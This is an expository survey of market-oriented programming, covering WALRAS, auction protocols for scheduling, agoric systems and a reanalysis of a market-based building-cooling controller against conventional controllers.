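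In the test scenario, two clients stood still near each other while a third approached from 30 units away, moving one unit per step. The weight a client put on a connection grew with the size of the other person's picture in its window and was zero when that person was out of view. As the third client came closer, it sold future bandwidth and bought current bandwidth. All three clients had higher utility than in a version without trade across time.

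Yamaki and colleagues state that WALRAS is guaranteed to converge in this class of economies, but they stopped the bidding before equilibrium and scaled the clients' shares to match the available bandwidth. Their results come from a simulator. They were still building the market into FreeWalk, where they expected network delays and client crashes to cause problems.

Two other projects used markets to allocate computation and to represent uncertainty. Doyle (1994), in *A Reasoning Economy for Planning and Replanning*, built RECON, which used WALRAS to decide what a reasoning program should compute next. The program's goals were consumers with endowments of computation, its procedures were producers, and the market auctioned chances to run on a single processor. When Doyle varied the cost of the bookkeeping procedures, the program sometimes revised its conclusions one at a time and sometimes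 saved the revisions for one larger update. Procedures could not be interrupted, however, so one that won a turn might run forever. David Pennock and Wellman designed a market for Bayesian inference, the updating of probabilities on evidence. Wellman (1997) cites this market as a way to represent uncertainty through contingent goods, which pay out only if some event happens. The price of such a good can serve as an estimate of the event's probability.

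### Two jobs and two time slots

Machine time often comes in whole slots, and a job that gets half of what it needs may be worth nothing. In *Auction Protocols for Decentralized Scheduling*, Wellman, Walsh and colleagues (2001) studied a factory with eight one-hour slots to sell. Each customer agent has one job, with a length, a deadline and a value in dollars, and the factory has a reserve price for each slot, the least it will accept. Each agent's utility is quasi-linear, meaning that it is the value of the agent's slots plus the money it holds. This makes the values of different agents comparable, so the best schedule is the one with the highest total value.

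In their example, the customers want more than eight hours in total. Prices of $6.25 for the first three slots and $3.25 for the other five still clear the market. One customer gets nothing, and the total value is $40.50, the highest possible.

Wellman and colleagues prove a version of the first welfare theorem for such markets. If clearing prices exist, the schedule they support has the highest total value. This is because each agent holds the slots that give it the largest surplus (value minus cost), and the slots' total price is the same whoever holds them.

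The difficulty is that clearing prices may not exist. Suppose there are two slots with reserve prices of zero. A long job needs both slots and is worth 10. A short job needs either slot and is worth 6. The best schedule is plain, since the long job adds 10 and the short job only 6. But no prices support it:

- If the long job gets both slots, the short job must prefer to have none, so each slot must cost at least 6. The pair then costs at least 12, which is more than the long job is worth.
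- If the short job gets a slot, the other slot goes unsold, so its price must be zero. The short job's agent would switch to the free slot unless its own is free too, and if both are free, the long job's agent wants them.
- If nobody gets a slot, both prices must be zero, and both agents want to buy.

Total demand jumps over the right number as the price rises:

| Price of each slot | Slots wanted for the long job | Slots wanted for the short job | Total (2 available) |
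|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 5.50 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wellman and colleagues give the same example with values of 3 and 2. They adapted it from the economists McAfee and McMillan, who had used it to show that an auction of US radio spectrum might have no equilibrium.

Complements alone do not rule out an equilibrium. Scarf's economy consists entirely of complements and has one, although tâtonnement cannot find it. The long job's two slots are complements, but here the slots and jobs are also indivisible. If half a job were worth half as much and slots could be split, a price of 5 per slot would clear both markets. The short job would take half of each slot, and the long job's agent, which breaks even at that price, would take the other halves. The total value would be 6 + 5 = 11, which exceeds the 10 that any real schedule can achieve. The market with divisible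 slots and jobs therefore gives an upper limit of the kind that Birmingham and colleagues wanted for their designs.

Equilibrium prices always exist when every job needs just one slot. But Wellman and colleagues show that for any job that needs two or more slots and is worth more than those slots' reserve prices, adding one-slot jobs can produce a problem with no equilibrium. If the job needs λ slots, λ − 1 one-slot jobs are enough.

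### Auctions for the same problem

The group tried three kinds of auction, each of which takes account of larger combinations of slots than the one before.

The simplest protocol runs a separate ascending auction for each slot. A new bid must beat the highest bid so far by a fixed step ε, and nobody may withdraw a bid. Each agent bids on the slots that would give it the largest surplus at current prices. When bidding stops, the highest bidder for each slot wins it and pays its bid.

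This works well when each job needs one slot. If κ is the number of slots or the number of agents, whichever is smaller, the final schedule's value is within κε(1 + κ) of the best possible. With five jobs, eight slots and a step ε of $0.10, the auctions lose at most $3. A smaller step lowers this limit but requires more messages.

With longer jobs, the protocol can leave an agent paying for something useless. Suppose bids rise in steps of 1 and the long job's agent leads in both auctions at 4. The short job's agent then bids 5 for the first slot. The long job's agent would have to bid 6 to win it back, for a total of 10 and no gain, so it stops. It still owes 4 for the second slot, which is worthless alone, and the schedule is worth 6 instead of 10. Wellman and colleagues construct cases in which the loss is arbitrarily large.

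They also tried closing the auctions one at a time and reopening the bidding after each. If the second slot's auction closes first, the long job's agent has to pay the 4 whatever happens next. Getting the first slot would now add the full 10, so it outbids the short job's agent, and the best schedule results. If the first slot's auction closes first, the short job keeps that slot and the schedule does not improve. The bids alone are not enough to determine which order is better. In another of the group's examples, reopening lowered the total value from 13 to either 12 or 5, depending on the order.

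The next design sells combinations of slots as goods of the form "y slots no later than time z", which is all that matters to a job with a deadline. Eight slots give 36 such goods, compared with 255 possible bundles. In the two-slot problem, the market can charge 6.50 for one slot and 9.50 for a pair. The long job's agent buys the pair, the short job's agent buys nothing, and neither would prefer a different purchase at those prices. Bundle prices restore an equilibrium because a pair can now cost less than two single slots.

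However, combination prices can also support a bad schedule. With a second short job worth 6, the best schedule gives each short job one slot, for a total value of 12, and a price of 5.50 per slot would support it. But prices of 6.50 for one slot and 9.50 for a pair also clear the market, with the long job holding both slots, for a total value of 10. With n agents, the best schedule can be worth n − 1 times as much as the worst equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues suggested opening combination markets only after markets for single slots had failed.

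Hall and Liu (2011), in *On auction protocols for decentralized scheduling*, showed that these markets may have no optimal equilibrium even if reserve prices never rise over the day and long enough bundles are on sale, contrary to what Wellman's group thought it had proved. They also showed that the group's method for finding an optimal equilibrium can fail even when one exists.

The last mechanism, the generalised Vickrey auction, does not price goods. Each agent reports how much it values every outcome, and the auctioneer computes the best schedule. Each agent then pays the value the others lose because it takes part. In the two-slot problem, the long job's agent pays 6, because the short job would otherwise have run. An agent's payment does not depend on its own report, so the agent gains nothing by exaggerating or understating its value.

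This mechanism always finds the best schedule if agents report truthfully, which is in their interest. It takes more computation, since the auctioneer has to solve the scheduling problem once with all the agents and again with each agent left out. When jobs need several slots, each of these problems is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The auctioneer also needs every agent's full value function, which makes it the central planner that market-oriented programming was meant to avoid.

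There is another cost when the seller's value is private too. Suppose a buyer values a slot at 10 and the seller values it at 4. To give both a reason to report their values truthfully, the mechanism charges the buyer 4 and pays the seller 10, so someone else has to supply 6. In *Flexible double auctions for electronic commerce*, Wurman, Walsh and Wellman (1998) found a similar limit in a broad family of auctions with many buyers and sellers. Under some conditions, these auctions can make truthful bids the best choice for buyers or for sellers, but not for both.

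### From equilibria to trading agents

Much of the scheduling work belonged to the Michigan Adaptive Resource eXchange (MARX), which aimed to let computer systems survive attacks and failures by moving their remaining resources to the most valuable tasks. *Survivability through Market-Based Adaptivity*, by Eggleston, Jamin and colleagues, describes a market for space in web caches, which store copies of popular documents. The cache multiplies each document's number of requests by the value of each request per unit of data, and keeps the documents with the highest results. For example, it prefers a document with 30 requests at a value of 5 to one with 100 requests at a value of 1. In simulations on two weeks of logs from a large cache, this rule gave users more value than rules that ignored how much each request was worth. But it relies on values reported by the document owners, who gain by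 misreporting them, so the project also tested periodic auctions designed to remove that incentive.

MARX also covered supply chains, where a producer needs all of its inputs before it can deliver anything. Walsh and Wellman (2011), in *Decentralized Supply Chain Formation*, put prices on the products traded at each stage of a chain. As in the scheduling model, the outcome is optimal whenever the market reaches a competitive equilibrium.

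By the late 1990s, software was starting to trade in real markets, which gave the group another reason to study auctions. Wellman and Wurman (1998), in *Market-aware agents for a multiagent world*, argued that developers should build agents that can deal with whatever markets they encounter. An agent that enters someone else's auction needs a strategy, unlike the price-takers in WALRAS. The group had already built the Michigan Internet AuctionBot, a configurable server on which people and programs could set up auctions and bid in them.

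Much of the later work was about finding such strategies. In *Price Prediction Strategies for Market-Based Scheduling*, MacKie-Mason, Osepayshvili and colleagues (2004) returned to agents that need several slots from separate auctions and risk winning only some of them. Their agents use an uncertain forecast of final prices to decide whether to bid and on which slots. For instance, if the long job's agent forecast a price of 5.50 per slot, it would never bid, so it would not end up owing 4 for a slot it cannot use.

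MacKie-Mason and Wellman (2006), in *Automated Markets and Trading Agents*, explain that the bidding becomes too complex to solve on paper when an auction's goods do not match the combinations that agents want. They recommend simulation, in which a researcher picks a set of candidate strategies, runs them against one another many times to estimate how much each earns, and solves the resulting smaller game. Their main case study is an annual competition in which each entrant's agent shops for travel. They consider it unusual for a designer to control both the market and the agents in it, as Wellman did with his transport economy.

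## Why use economic theory as a blueprint for machines and not as a model of people?

Economists use theory to explain what people do, so they have to revise it when people behave differently. A designer who writes the agents can instead use the theory to specify what they should do. In the three-program economy, program A spends half its income on processor time because its utility function makes that the best choice. If it spent 60%, its programmer would look for a bug rather than revise the theory.

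Ygge and Akkermans (1999), in *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control*, take microeconomic theory as given and ask how it can help to build computer systems that allocate resources well. Whether the theory describes human behaviour is not the critical issue for them. They note that hardly anyone believes people consult explicit utility functions, but such functions are a compact way to store a person's preferences in a program. Radhakrishnan, Sandholm and Wellman, in *Market-Oriented Approaches to Multiagent Systems*, expect theories that predict people's behaviour poorly to be very accurate for software agents, because programmers design the agents to follow those theories.

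### Where the argument came from

Ygge and Akkermans trace the word "blueprints" to Kurose and Simha's *A microeconomic approach to optimal resource allocation in distributed computer systems* (1989). Kurose and Simha wanted to divide a file among the computers in a network. Keeping the whole file on the best-connected computer cuts the time that requests spend travelling, but then every request queues at the same machine.

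In a simplified version, a request takes 1 unit of time to reach the first computer and 2 to reach the second, and then waits for twice the fraction of the file that the computer holds. If the first computer holds a fraction x, the average time per request is

x·(1 + 2x) + (1 − x)·(2 + 2(1 − x)).

Each computer reports its marginal cost, the rate at which the average time rises as its own share of the file grows. If x is the first computer's share, the marginal cost is 1 + 4x for the first computer and 6 − 4x for the second. With half the file each, they report 3 and 4, which average 3.5. The algorithm moves some of the file to the computer with the below-average marginal cost. If each share changes by a quarter of the gap between the average and the computer's own figure, the first computer's share rises to 0.625. Both then report 3.5, and the average time falls from 2.5 to about 2.44.

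This is the kind of resource-oriented search that Ygge and Akkermans later used for several goods. They doubt that Kurose and Simha's version counts as a market, since it has no prices and no trade-off between goods, though they show that it can be rewritten as one. In *Markets as Global Scheduling Mechanisms* (2002), Nakai traces the procedure to Geoffrey Heal's model of economic planning and objects that it depends on honest reports. A computer could benefit by exaggerating, so Nakai does not count the scheme as an application of economics, and rejects WALRAS for the same reason. Someone who uses the theory as a blueprint would reply that the programmer wrote the computers' reporting code and made it honest. That reply works only when one designer controls all the code, and otherwise Nakai's objection holds.

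In *The Economic Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (1995), Wellman argued more broadly that every computation bears on some choice of action, and every choice uses resources that could have gone elsewhere. He admitted that this was a tautology so far, but it has practical value because a program with an explicit account of resources can weigh partial success in one activity against partial success in another. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) also already assumed rationality. Allen Newell had proposed in 1982 that they predict a machine's behaviour from its knowledge and goals, on the principle that it picks actions that lead to those goals.

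Wellman was more cautious about decentralisation. Human brains are physically separate and communicate slowly and unreliably, so economists have to study decentralised decisions. Computers communicate more directly and a designer can rearrange them, which makes the case for decentralising them "less straightforward". He based his case mainly on the growth of distributed systems and software agents. Two decades later, *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence* (Parkes and Wellman, 2015) still described AI as the attempt to build rational agents.

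### The complaint that real markets do not wait

Economists have long criticised tâtonnement as an account of how prices form, because people in real markets trade before any equilibrium exists. *Applicability of Markets to Global Scheduling in Grids* (Nakai and Van Der Wijngaart, 2003) quotes further questions from a standard textbook by Andreu Mas-Colell and co-authors about who is in charge of prices, why identical goods should have identical prices before equilibrium, and what sort of time passes between rounds.

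In a program, the auctioneer sets the prices, each good has one price because it has one auction, and time is a loop counter. Agents don't trade before prices settle because they have no code for doing so. Cheng and Wellman therefore say that the objection that observed markets don't work this way is not crucial when the purpose is to allocate resources.

Part of the complaint still applies in practice because, as Nakai and Van Der Wijngaart point out, an economy keeps changing, so an equilibrium solves the problem only for a while. The transport market with carriers needed 36 bidding cycles to come within 10% of the right cargo movements, so if entirely new orders arrived every 36 cycles, its plans would never get much closer. Small changes would do less harm, since the search could restart from the last prices. If the search is still too slow, the designer can let agents trade before prices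 settle, though this may lead to strategic bidding and wasted production.

### What the theorems guarantee in code

The strongest reason to borrow from economics is that it already contains many of the proofs a designer needs. Radhakrishnan and colleagues compare the literature to a cookbook, in which a designer looks up a type of agent and a list of desired properties and finds either a protocol or a proof that none exists. For price-taking agents under certain technical conditions, general equilibrium with common prices gives a Pareto optimal outcome. For strategic agents in a market, no protocol can give a Pareto optimal outcome and also make honesty every agent's best policy, whatever the others do. In some other cases, nobody has found a protocol or ruled one out.

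With quasi-linear utility, as in the scheduling markets, an equilibrium also maximises total value. Ygge showed in his 1998 thesis that any separable optimisation problem can therefore be turned into a market, and if the market has an equilibrium, it solves the problem. A problem is separable if its objective is a sum of terms that each depend on a single agent's share. The file problem is an example, since each computer's delay depends only on its own share. Ygge and Akkermans warn that the translation doesn't save any computation, because the equilibrium is hard to find whenever the best allocation is.

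A designer has to follow the theory exactly to rely on its results. Radhakrishnan and colleagues write that the results may no longer hold after a small change to the protocol, and that market-like controls added to an existing system often fail to deliver the desired properties. The economy must also satisfy the theorems' assumptions, and a programmer can guarantee only some of them. For example, they can make an agent take prices as given, but cannot make half a processor useful to a job that needs a whole one.

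Nakai and Van Der Wijngaart develop this objection for computing grids, which pool machines from several organisations. Many of the resources come in whole units. A job can also create an externality by making resources unavailable that it has not bought, for example when it fills a machine's memory and leaves the processors idle. They conclude that a market for computing resources is unlikely to meet the assumptions of general equilibrium theory. Their argument is convincing for processors and memory, and the scheduling problem with two slots shows how easily whole units can rule out an equilibrium. It is less convincing for network bandwidth, which divides smoothly.

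They also object that supporters of market-based schedulers rarely state what the schedule is supposed to achieve. Markets maximise market value, they argue, so calling the result efficient is circular unless the operator has a reason to care about market value. In an artificial economy, though, the designer also chooses the utility functions and endowments, and can use them to express a goal. Mullen and Wellman did this when they worked backwards from past demand for weather images. They needed full knowledge of the producers' costs, so the objection still applies to designers who know less.

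They also argue, less convincingly, that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that no market-based scheduler can be rational, serve more than one user and reach Pareto optimal outcomes for all possible preferences. But Arrow's theorem concerns rules that combine individual rankings into one complete ranking of all the options, and a market only has to select one allocation, without ranking the others.

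### Agents that other people write

Suppose a fourth program, D, joins the three-program economy. It brings 10 units of memory and spends half its income on memory and half on processor time. Programs A, B and C need no changes. D sends its bids to two auctions, and the price of processor time rises from 1 to 2, while the prices of memory and bandwidth stay at 1.

| Program | Before D joins | After D joins |
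|---|---|---|
| A | 5 processor time, 5 memory | 5 processor time, 10 memory |
| B | 5 memory, 5 bandwidth | 5 memory, 5 bandwidth |
| C | 5 bandwidth, 5 processor time | 5 bandwidth, 2.5 processor time |
| D | | 2.5 processor time, 5 memory |

Ygge and Akkermans count among the main advantages of markets that agents can come and go without any global change, because only supply and demand shift. That is true of the code, but the effects can reach every agent. Here, C loses half its processor time because of a newcomer that mostly deals in memory. A newcomer that treats goods as strong complements could do worse, by removing the gross substitutes condition that guaranteed convergence for the others.

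The same feature lets agents from different programmers work together, which is partly why Wellman kept each agent's internals private. In his 1995 essay he added that markets are society's default interface, so designers who can't dictate a protocol often have to use economic interactions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues note that real currency also connects a system to existing banks and courts.

This advantage conflicts with the blueprint argument. The theory describes the agents accurately because their designer made them follow it, and the designer can't do that for an outsider's agent. Hurwicz showed that even in the theory's simple economies, no process can combine Pareto optimal outcomes, private information and incentives for honesty unless there are too many traders for any one to matter. *Making Greed Work in Networks* describes how users behave without a centrally mandated algorithm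 as a question largely foreign to computer science. Wellman's suggestions in 1993 included dividing the economy among smaller agents, letting new ones enter freely, and hiding the market's structure so that agents can't easily exploit their influence on prices. A designer who admits outsiders needs a theory of strategic behaviour as well as a theory of equilibrium.

Evidence for this flexibility was thin for years. Six years after Wellman had called the method's advantages speculative, Ygge and Akkermans still described the main arguments for markets as largely conceptual, and said that markets must prove their value through acceptance by system designers. By their account, their test case did not show these advantages clearly, because it was an office building in which every office had the same thermal characteristics and none were added or removed.

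### What prices reveal

Ygge and Akkermans list another benefit of trading for money, which is that prices show which resources are most valuable and spending shows which agents use the most of them. With D in the economy, processor time costs twice as much as memory, which gives the machine's owner some idea of what to buy next. Agents also have less to work out. With 20 goods there are 20 prices but more than a million possible combinations, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues point out that an agent can value each good separately on a common scale.

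This works because a price measures the value of a little more of a good. Prices are a poor guide to large changes, which move the prices themselves. They also depend on who owns what. When the designer moved memory from B to A in the earlier example, the machine still had 10 units of each resource, but bandwidth became relatively cheap because the agents that wanted it had become poorer.

Nakai and Van Der Wijngaart add that a price doesn't show what caused it. Memory may cost more because a new job has arrived or because a memory module has failed. An agent that only wants to buy memory can ignore the difference, but an operator who has to fix the machine needs to know which it is. Wellman notes that prices are closely related to Lagrange multipliers, which measure how much the result of a constrained optimisation problem would improve if a limit were slightly looser. A central optimiser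 can report these multipliers too, so markets are not the only source of such figures.

### How much communication a market saves

In 1993 Wellman wrote that competitive markets coordinate agents with minimal communication. He meant "minimal" in the technical sense used by Hurwicz, Stanley Reiter and other economists, who measured communication by how many numbers are needed to confirm an equilibrium.

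Suppose that somebody sends the three original programs a proposed set of prices and trades. Each program checks the proposal against its own utility function and endowment, without knowing anything about the others. If nobody objects and the trades balance, the proposal is a competitive equilibrium. The message needs only six numbers:

- two price ratios
- A's purchases of memory and bandwidth, 5 and 0, since its budget then determines how much processor time it sells
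- B's purchases of bandwidth and processor time, also 5 and 0, since its budget determines how much memory it sells.

C's trades follow from the others', because every purchase needs a matching sale. With n agents and k goods, the same reasoning gives n·(k − 1) numbers, which is the dimension of the messages. Nakai and Van Der Wijngaart report Hurwicz's result that no process with a lower dimension always reaches Pareto optimal outcomes under the classical assumptions. James Jordan showed in 1982 that, under some further conditions, the competitive process is the only one that always reaches them with messages of this dimension.

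However, the dimension is a poor measure of network traffic. It counts a number as one unit however many digits it has. One could even pack two numbers into one by alternating their digits, so that 0.37 and 0.52 become 0.3572, and the theorems need a smoothness condition to exclude such encodings. The dimension also ignores the computation inside each agent. Most importantly, it covers only the final check, not the search for prices.

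The transport problem shows how large the search can be. A planner who knows the map needs 16 numbers, two cost coefficients for each of the seven links plus the two cargo orders. The market with carriers needed roughly 650 bids to get within 1% of the answer, and each bid in WALRAS is a whole curve.

Nakai and Van Der Wijngaart make a related calculation. If n agents each send one message to a centre and get one reply, that takes 2n messages. If each agent instead informs every other agent directly, it takes n·(n − 1). For ten agents, the totals are 20 and 90. This isn't a fair comparison for WALRAS, because agents in a market with an auctioneer don't all message each other. But textbook tâtonnement still needs more messages than a central planner, because it takes about 2n in every round and the planner needs them only once.

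Their best objection is that artificial agents may make the market redundant. An agent can bid for a user only if someone has written the user's preferences into it, so the scheduler could collect those preferences directly and compute the allocation. This is clearly right for the three programs, each of which could describe its endowment and utility function in one line. It is less clearly right for a planner that has to solve a large routing problem to find its demand at a single price, because it has no short formula to send. The objection also fails when the agents' owners refuse to disclose what they know. Ygge and Akkermans favour markets, but after comparing them with central controllers, they advise caution with arguments about distributed information when conventional methods are available.

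Message dimension does influence design in some cases. Resource-oriented methods like Kurose and Simha's need higher-dimensional messages than price adjustment does. With 100 agents and 10 goods, an auctioneer that adjusts prices can broadcast the same 10 numbers to everyone, while one that adjusts quantities has to send 1,000, since each agent has its own allocation. The agents send back 1,000 numbers in both cases, which may be why Hurwicz, according to Nakai, called the importance of the difference "somewhat controversial". In *Design and Analysis of the Progressive Second Price Auction*, Lazar and Semret (1998) kept messages very small so that their auction could price network bandwidth in real time. Each bid contains only a quantity and a price per unit.

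### Markets without an equilibrium computation

Besides general equilibrium, programmers can take from economics a debate about central planning. In the 1930s the economist Oskar Lange argued that a socialist planning board could act as Walras's auctioneer, adjusting prices by trial and error until supply met demand. Friedrich Hayek replied that the knowledge a planner needs is scattered among people, changes constantly and often comes to light only when they compete. Nakai and Van Der Wijngaart use this debate to argue against market-based schedulers. A programmer who runs WALRAS is roughly in the position of Lange's planning board, but has an easier job because the agents' preferences are already in code.

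Miller and Drexler took Hayek's side in *Markets and Computation*. They proposed "agoric" systems, named after the Greek *agora*, a meeting and market place. Programmers already hid each object's data from other objects. Miller and Drexler compared this to property rights because it lets an object plan without interference. They wanted to extend such rights to processor time and memory, which operating systems allocated by general rules, regardless of how much a particular task mattered.

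With prices, each object can use its own knowledge to decide which resources to use. For example, an object may hold a result that others request 3 times a minute and that costs 2 to recompute. It should keep the result as long as the memory to store it costs less than 6 a minute. If that price rises to 7, the object should discard the result and recompute it on request.

In this design, programmers supply simple starting strategies, and no auctioneer searches for prices that clear every market at once. One strategy is a processor auction in which waiting tasks automatically raise their bids. Another is a rent system in which objects pay to keep the other objects they need in memory, and the system deletes any object that can't pay its rent. *Incentive Engineering* (1988), the companion paper, describes these strategies as scaffolding to be replaced as the system evolves. Miller and Drexler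 also expected small objects to group into "firms" that use direct instructions internally, because accounting and negotiation would cost more than small transactions are worth. They took this idea from Ronald Coase's 1937 explanation of why companies exist.

This approach allows for the change and discovery that Hayek thought essential, but gives up the welfare theorems' guarantee. Miller and Drexler pointed instead to laboratory auctions in which people with very little information quickly reached the prices that theory predicts, and to similar results with simple software traders. These results don't hold for every set of connected markets. In the later laboratory version of Scarf's economy, prices orbited the equilibrium.

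The contract net, which Reid Smith and Randall Davis developed around 1980, borrowed even less from economics. A program with a task announces it, other programs bid to do it, and the first program awards the contract to the bidder it judges most suitable. A bid might describe a computer's location or sensors, but it did not have to include a price. Wellman observes that the original bidding mechanism included no economic notions.

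In 1993 Tuomas Sandholm added them by having programs calculate marginal costs. If one delivery firm's lorry already passes a customer and another's would need a long detour, the first firm can do the job for less, and both gain if the second pays the first to do it. Each pair of programs settles its own price, so the same service can have several prices at once. Radhakrishnan and colleagues see advantages in this because the programs can trade as they go without global coordination, while a general equilibrium might take impractically long to find in a large market. They also note that fewer theoretical results apply to local prices than to prices shared across the market.

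## Does a market do better than a central controller?

Bernardo Huberman and Scott Clearwater made a well-known claim in 1994 and 1995 that a market cooled an office building better than standard controllers did. They gave each office a software agent and let the agents trade cold air in an auction. Ygge and Akkermans rebuilt the auction in a simulation and removed its parts one at a time to see which mattered. They then tried to outperform it with a better controller and with a better market.

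### The building and the measure

The simulated building has 100 offices along one pipe of cold air, spread evenly over its four sides. An office can use at most half of the air that reaches it, and the rest flows on to the next. The outdoor temperature peaks at 35°C at four in the afternoon, when the sun also heats the west side. By the model's equations, keeping every office at 20°C at that hour takes about 172 units of cooling. Ygge and Akkermans capped the supply at 140 units.

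They kept Huberman and Clearwater's measure of success, which is how evenly the offices deviate from their set temperatures. If three offices are set to 20°C and their actual temperatures are 20.3, 20.1 and 19.9, they deviate by 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1 degrees, and the standard deviation is about 0.16. A perfect score is zero, which the offices would reach if all three were at 20.1 or if all three were at 30.

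The conventional method gives each office its own controller, which works without any information about the other offices. Every minute it changes the office's air supply by

10 × (actual temperature − set temperature).

The controller therefore requests 3 more units for the office at 20.3°C. In this model an extra unit cools an office by about a tenth of a degree in a minute, so the request is roughly enough to correct the error within a minute. When air is unlimited, every office stays within 0.06 degrees of its set temperature. Under the cap, the offices near the inlet take what they need, about 1.7 units each at four o'clock, and the air runs out at around the eightieth office. The last offices heat up, and the standard deviation rises steeply.

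### Huberman and Clearwater's auction

In the auction described in Clearwater's patent for Xerox, *Auction-based control system for energy resource management in a building*, a central workstation collects a bid from every thermostat once a minute during office hours. Each bid gives a quantity of cold air and a price. The workstation finds the price at which purchases and sales match, then opens the buyers' valves and closes the sellers'.

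An office could decide whether to buy or sell by comparing its temperature with its own setting. On a hot afternoon, though, every office would be too warm, so every office would want to buy and none would sell. The auction therefore uses

t = (set temperature / actual temperature) × (average actual temperature / average set temperature),

where the averages cover the whole building. An office sells if t is above 1 and buys if t is below 1. For example, if two offices are set to 20°C and their temperatures are 22 and 24, the average is 23. The cooler office has a t of 1.05 and sells air, although it is two degrees too warm.

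Ygge and Akkermans simulated the hours from 3 to 7 p.m. The auction reduced the standard deviation to a tenth or less of what independent controllers achieved, which confirmed Huberman and Clearwater's claim. The original papers did not give the formula that turns a purchase into a valve movement, so Ygge and Akkermans assumed a linear relationship. Bengt Johannesson, a master's student, later rebuilt all the simulations independently and verified them.

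*Market-based temperature control system and method* (Huberman and Clearwater, 2004) later extended the idea from offices to data centres, with agents for different regions of one open room.

### Taking the auction apart

In the original rules, an agent's money depends on how far its valve is open, and its bid price depends on its money and on temperatures. Ygge and Akkermans removed these links in turn, then removed the auction. They separately tuned each version's one free parameter, the total quantity that the agents bid for in each round.

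| Version | Best total quantity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Original auction | 64 | baseline |
| Without money | 66 | about the same |
| Also with fixed bid prices | 65 | about the same |
| Also without the auction | 17 | about ten times smaller |

Money made no difference because it barely affected the bids. An agent's money could vary between 100 and 200, but the number used to calculate its price then varied only between 1999.86 and 2000. Agents also could not save money from one round to the next. In the third version, every seller asked 10 and every buyer offered 100, so any price in between was acceptable to both sides. If sellers offered more air than buyers wanted, the auctioneer picked at random which of them could sell.

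In the last version, each agent carries out its own bid without waiting for a trading partner. An agent that would have bid for 2 units opens its valve by that amount, and one that would have offered 2 units closes its valve by the same amount.

The version without an auction can work because the agents already have the information that an auction normally collects. Each one knows the average temperature and the average setting before it bids, so it can tell whether it is better or worse off than the rest of the building. The independent controllers lacked this information. Ygge and Akkermans concluded that Huberman and Clearwater had compared two systems with different information, and that this explained the difference in results.

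Dropping the auction improved the score, instead of leaving it unchanged, because the bidding formula had a flaw and the measure had a loophole. If two offices are set to 20°C and their temperatures are 19°C and 21°C, the cooler one has a t of 20/19, which is 0.053 above 1, and the warmer one has a t of 20/21, which is 0.048 below 1. Quantities are proportional to these gaps, so the cooler office offers about a tenth more air than the warmer one requests. In the auction, some cool offices therefore fail to sell and stay too cool. Without the auction, they reduce their supply anyway, which makes the offices more alike but leaves some cold air unused. The whole building can get warmer while its score improves. Ygge and Akkermans called this solution pathological and required their later designs to use all the available air.

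### An ordinary controller with the same information

If the averages are what matters, a conventional controller should benefit from them too. Ygge and Akkermans changed the controller's rule so that each office corrects only the part of its error that other offices don't share:

change in supply = 10 × (office's deviation − average deviation).

In the example with three offices, the average deviation is 0.1 degrees. The controller changes the offices' air by 2, 0 and −2 units, and all three end at about 20.1°C. The changes always add up to zero, so the controller redistributes the air without wasting any. In the simulation, the controller did about as well as the version without an auction and roughly ten times better than the original auction.

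This weakens Huberman and Clearwater's argument for using a market. They had written that a central controller would need a perfect model of a building to run it optimally, and that such a model is seldom available. The controller that beat their auction uses no model of the building, only two averages that the auction also used. It is also easier to analyse, since engineers have standard methods for checking whether such controllers are stable.

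### A market that works without the averages

Ygge and Akkermans then designed an equilibrium market in which each agent uses only its own office's data. The good is a change in air supply, written ΔF, and the agent's utility is

u = −α²(ΔF − φ)² + m.

Here φ is the change the office's own controller would make if air were unlimited, m is money, and α is how much one unit of air changes the office's temperature. The product α(ΔF − φ) is therefore the number of degrees by which the office misses its target, and the agent's loss is its square.

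At price p, a change of ΔF costs p·ΔF, and the agent receives money if it gives up air. It picks the ΔF that maximises

−α²(ΔF − φ)² − p·ΔF.

The slope of this expression is −2α²(ΔF − φ) − p. Setting it to zero gives the agent's demand function:

ΔF = φ − p/(2α²).

Air only moves between offices, so the changes must add up to zero. Adding up the demand functions gives the clearing price,

p = 2 × (average of φ) / (average of 1/α²),

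and putting this price back into the demand function gives each office's allocation:

ΔF = φ − (average of φ) / (α² × average of 1/α²).

For the three offices, φ is 3, 1 and −1. If temperature is measured in tenths of a degree, α is about 1 for each. The average of φ is 1, so the price is 2, and the changes are 3 − 1 = 2, 1 − 1 = 0 and −1 − 1 = −2. The first office buys two units of air from the third for 4, and the second trades nothing.

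The controller with averages made these same changes. When all offices have the same α, the allocation formula simplifies to φ minus the average of φ, which is the controller's rule. Ygge and Akkermans infer from this proof that the controller's simulated results also hold for the market. They conclude that local data combined with communication through the market produces global control.

The equality holds only while no valve reaches its limit. Suppose the third office is receiving 1.5 units, so it cannot give up 2. The controller would still order 2 more units for the first office, and the orders would exceed the supply by half a unit. If the third agent builds the limit into its demand function, the market price rises to 2.5, and the changes become 1.75, −0.25 and −1.5, which add up to zero. Ygge and Akkermans expected the two methods to give similar results in many practical cases.

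The market can leave temperatures slightly uneven when offices respond differently to air. Suppose the second office is larger, so that a unit of air changes its temperature by only a twentieth of a degree, and it is at 20.05°C, so that φ is still 1. The price is now 1, and the changes are 2.5, −1 and −1.5. The offices end at 20.05, 20.10 and 20.05°C, whereas changes of 2.25, −0.5 and −1.75 would have brought all three to 20.075°C. This happens because the market's utility functions add up squared deviations from the target temperatures, and that sum also depends on how warm the building is overall. Ygge and Akkermans's proof that the market minimises their measure allows for this, since it takes the average temperature as given.

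The market is also only partly decentralised, because every minute the auctioneer collects a demand function from each of the 100 offices and adds them up. When the values of α are equal, each office's demand function depends on a single number, its φ, so the auctioneer adds up 100 numbers, much as a central controller would to find the average. The offices can then get that average from the price, since p/2 in the example equals the average of φ. The market does hide the offices' details better than a central controller would. The auctioneer never needs to know an office's temperature, its setting or how it calculated φ, so an office could switch to another kind of controller without telling anyone.

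### Why a market can match the best optimiser but not beat it

The market matches the controller because the agents have quasi-linear utility. As in the scheduling markets, this makes an equilibrium maximise total value. Karlsson, Ygge and Andersson prove more broadly, in *Market-based Approaches to Optimization*, that with such utility any Pareto optimal allocation maximises total value.

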